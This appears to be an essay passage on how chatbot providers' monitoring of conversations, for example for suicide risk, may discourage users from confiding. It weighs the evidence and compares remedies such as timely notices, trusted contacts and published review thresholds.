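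Even the fear of prosecution doesn't always stop people from telling chatbots sensitive things. Some US states made abortion a crime after the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to it in 2022. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some women feared the government could subpoena their chats about abortion, or that the chatbot might flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details about their reproductive health, often because they wanted answers that fitted their situation, though the women who were most afraid may not have been the ones who shared most.

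*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a mismatch between the privacy users say they want and what they reveal. Public collections of chats contain health conditions, locations and even passport numbers. People who consider themselves careful also reveal personal information indirectly, for instance by pasting in an email that mentions a clinic.

People who use chatbots for emotional support accept the privacy risk because other help is unavailable, too expensive or too embarrassing to ask for, according to Vecchione and colleagues. This is a better explanation than the one economists might give, that these users don't value their privacy very highly. Someone in that position can mind the monitoring a great deal and still prefer it to having nobody to talk to.

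All this evidence comes from people who were still using chatbots, so it can't show how many others stopped confiding once they knew about the monitoring.

People may also know about a risk without thinking about it while they type. A user who read last year that staff can open chats may give it no thought during a bad night. Repeating the warning doesn't necessarily help, since people learn to click past it, as Weisband and Kiesler foresaw in 1996. This weakens the dilemma, but for a worrying reason. Users who have stopped noticing a warning hold back little because it no longer informs them.

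### Warnings, private modes and second thoughts

People are more likely to take in a warning if it appears when they are about to reveal something. For *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT that warns users at that moment. When a user presses send, a panel lists any names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth or similar details in the message. The user can remove each detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one, or send the message unchanged.

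The researchers tried the panel with ten computer science students, who worked on invented tasks such as drafting emails. Ten people are enough to improve the design but too few to tell whether such a panel makes anyone less candid. The panel also detects only identifying details, such as names, addresses and numbers, so it would give no warning about a confession like *I have been drinking before work*.

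Letting people edit their answers afterwards may protect them while reducing candour less. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some couldn't change their answers, some could edit the transcript freely at the end, and the rest could edit it with help from software that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The researchers told both editing groups in advance that they could edit.

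People who had the software's help removed more identifying details, and their answers stayed as relevant and clear as other people's. People who edited freely sometimes revealed new things because they used the chance to elaborate. All three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, even though the group with the software's help had protected its privacy better. Using AI in job interviews is a fairly mild secret, so the result may not carry over to disclosures about crime or suicide. It suggests that a provider could help users hide their identities without discouraging them from describing their problems.

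Another approach is to promise that the chatbot will forget. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a stranger who wouldn't remember the conversation with one that posed as a companion who would. Each participant had two sessions, one about loneliness and one about hobbies. When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger. When hobbies came first, there was no clear difference in comfort, and people enjoyed the companion more.

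The "stranger" chatbot promised to forget what people typed, but the researchers logged all of it to fix faults and count words. They didn't read the logs, and an ethics board had approved the study. Still, participants felt more comfortable because of a promise that covered the chatbot's memory but not the researchers' records. A temporary chat can mislead people in the same way, since the provider may still hold a copy.

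Consent terms also seem to matter, at least when people read them. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people to each rate 12 imaginary studies involving conversations with a language model. People were less willing to take part if the researchers would keep the data longer or let more people see it, and more willing if the researchers would anonymise it. Surprisingly, they were also more willing if the data would help train or personalise a model. If chatbot users feel the same way, telling them that humans read their conversations might reduce candour more than telling them that the conversations are used for training. But rating the terms of an imaginary study is very different from deciding whether to tell a chatbot about a suicide plan.

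None of these experiments randomly gave some users of a real chatbot an honest notice about humans reading their chats and then measured what they confided. A provider could run that experiment most easily, but it would have to measure the effect without exposing what users confided to more readers.

### How closer monitoring can help no more people

Suppose a provider wants to help users who are thinking about suicide. The number it helps depends on four things:

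people helped = people at risk × share who disclose × share of those whom the provider detects × share of those whom the response helps

Closer monitoring should raise the share of people the provider detects, but it may lower the share who disclose if users know about it. The table shows a hypothetical case of 10,000 people at risk.

| | Light monitoring | Closer monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| People who disclose | 6,000 (60%) | 4,000 (40%) |
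| Of those, people the provider detects | 3,000 (50%) | 3,000 (75%) |
| Of those, people the response helps | 600 (20%) | 600 (20%) |
| People who disclose but go undetected | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| People who never disclose | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Closer monitoring improves the results in the provider's records, but the provider helps the same number of people as before. It catches three-quarters of the people who disclose instead of half, and the number it misses falls from 3,000 to 1,000. The records leave out another 2,000 people who have stopped confiding.

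Closer monitoring helps more people only if it raises detection by a larger factor than it lowers disclosure. Here detection rises by half, so a one-third fall in disclosure cancels the gain. It is hard to say whether a real notice would reduce disclosure that much. The students' willingness to disclose was about 16% lower when they heard nothing than when they heard a promise. If a notice lowered disclosure by the same proportion, closer monitoring would help about 755 people. If disclosure halved, as it did at the low end of the range for soldiers answering under their own names, closer monitoring would help only 450. Disclosure would probably fall most among people who could lose a job, custody of a child or a security clearance.

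The people who stop confiding may also be the ones at greatest risk. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Participants ranked six chatbot responses to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a human. The researchers scored each person's ranking from −3 to +3, with positive scores meaning a preference for resources or a human.

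| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Some suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The people at highest risk scored near zero, so on average they neither favored nor opposed being put in touch with help. But they were much less keen on it than the people who needed it least. Some had practical reasons to be wary. Of all participants, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to look after him if she was admitted to a hospital.

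The formula leaves out any benefit from the conversation itself. Someone who stops confiding in software loses the relief of putting a fear into words, and won't see the crisis line it might have shown them. But someone who tells a friend instead may be better off. The formula also omits the harm from false alarms, which closer monitoring would probably increase.

It does suggest that improving the response may be a safer way to help. If the share of people the response helps rose from 20% to 25% under light monitoring, the provider would help 750 people, and nobody would have a new reason to stay silent. There is some military evidence for this. Psychiatric News describes an earlier study by Warner in which more soldiers engaged with care when they saw a mental health professional immediately after screening than when they were referred to a later appointment elsewhere.

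### Telling users at the moment they disclose

People who use chatbots for support say they want to know the limits of their privacy. Participants surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues rated the importance of openness about those limits at 4.34 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for emotional warmth. A provider that withholds this information can hardly argue that its users would rather not have it. Staying silent is less serious than falsely promising confidentiality, but a provider still misleads its users if it knows they are mistaken and benefits from the mistake.

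The clearest remedy is a short notice when a conversation turns to something sensitive. When the subject is suicide, the notice might explain that software checks for signs of danger, that trained staff may read the conversation in serious cases, and whom those staff might contact. The user could then decide how much more to say. A link to a privacy policy wouldn't be enough, because few people read one in the middle of a crisis.

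The notice is hard to time. If it appears after the user has sent the message, the provider already has the message. To warn the user beforehand, software would have to read the draft, preferably on the user's own device so that the provider never receives words the user deletes. And a notice that appears just as someone types that they want to die could make them feel shut out. It would be kinder for the chatbot to acknowledge what the person said and then explain the limits. Participants in the survey most liked a similar reply, in which the chatbot acknowledges the person before showing crisis resources.

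An accurate notice could also increase candour among people who overestimate the consequences of disclosure. A user might assume that mentioning suicide will bring the police, although OpenAI's published policy on contacting police concerns harm to others. Stating this plainly could reassure that user, as even a limited promise may have reassured the Californian students. But the provider would have to commit to the statement and not quietly change the policy later.

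### Letting users choose who hears

Letting users name a contact in advance avoids much of the conflict between encouraging candour and being honest about monitoring. Users know about the arrangement because they made it, and the message goes to someone they trust instead of a stranger. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works this way.

Some evidence suggests that pointing people toward friends and family works better than pointing them toward professionals. Survey participants whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggesting professional or crisis support, which chatbots did far more reliably, had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The survey can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, because people with supportive friends may mention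 them more, which would prompt the chatbot to suggest them.

The same survey shows why a trusted contact can't be the only safeguard. Of the participants, 40.1% had turned to AI partly because they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 62.4% because they didn't want to burden or worry another person. For the second group, an alert would worry the person they were trying to spare. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) also warns that someone in crisis may find the feature hard to set up, so a provider should offer it while people are well.

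Letting teenagers choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to be alerted instead of a parent should preserve more candour. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a 1993 survey of 1,295 American high-school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. An alert that always goes to a parent could silence teenagers like these and endanger those whose distress comes from a parent. Parents could reasonably object to being left out when their child's life is in danger, so a provider might still alert them in the most urgent cases, as long as it tells teenagers this at the start.

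### Publishing when people read chats

A notice that staff "may review" conversations is accurate but nearly useless, because it is true whether a provider reads one chat in a million or all of them. Users can't judge the risk without knowing what leads staff to read a chat and how often they do.

Of the two illustrative classifiers for planned violence, the looser one exposed 1 harmless user in 1,000 to a human reader, and the stricter one exposed 1 in 100,000. If a provider ran them every week and false alarms fell at random, about 1 harmless user in 20 would have a chat read over a year under the looser classifier, compared with about 1 in 1,900 under the stricter one. Real false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people, so a provider should publish how many separate people it affects and which subjects most often cause false alarms.

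Publishing a threshold could help someone planning an attack stay just below it. A provider can limit this risk by describing the kind of danger that leads to human review, and how often review leads to a referral, without revealing the phrases or scores its software uses. A careful planner could probably guess already that mentioning a gun and a date would attract attention.

A published threshold for reading chats also reduces candour less when it is high. "We read your chat if our software detects signs that you may be about to kill someone" will worry fewer people than "we read chats to keep our community safe", even though the vaguer sentence sounds gentler. But users have to believe that the provider follows its rule. To help them verify this, a provider could let outside auditors check its figures, or build the rule into an encrypted service whose code outsiders can inspect.
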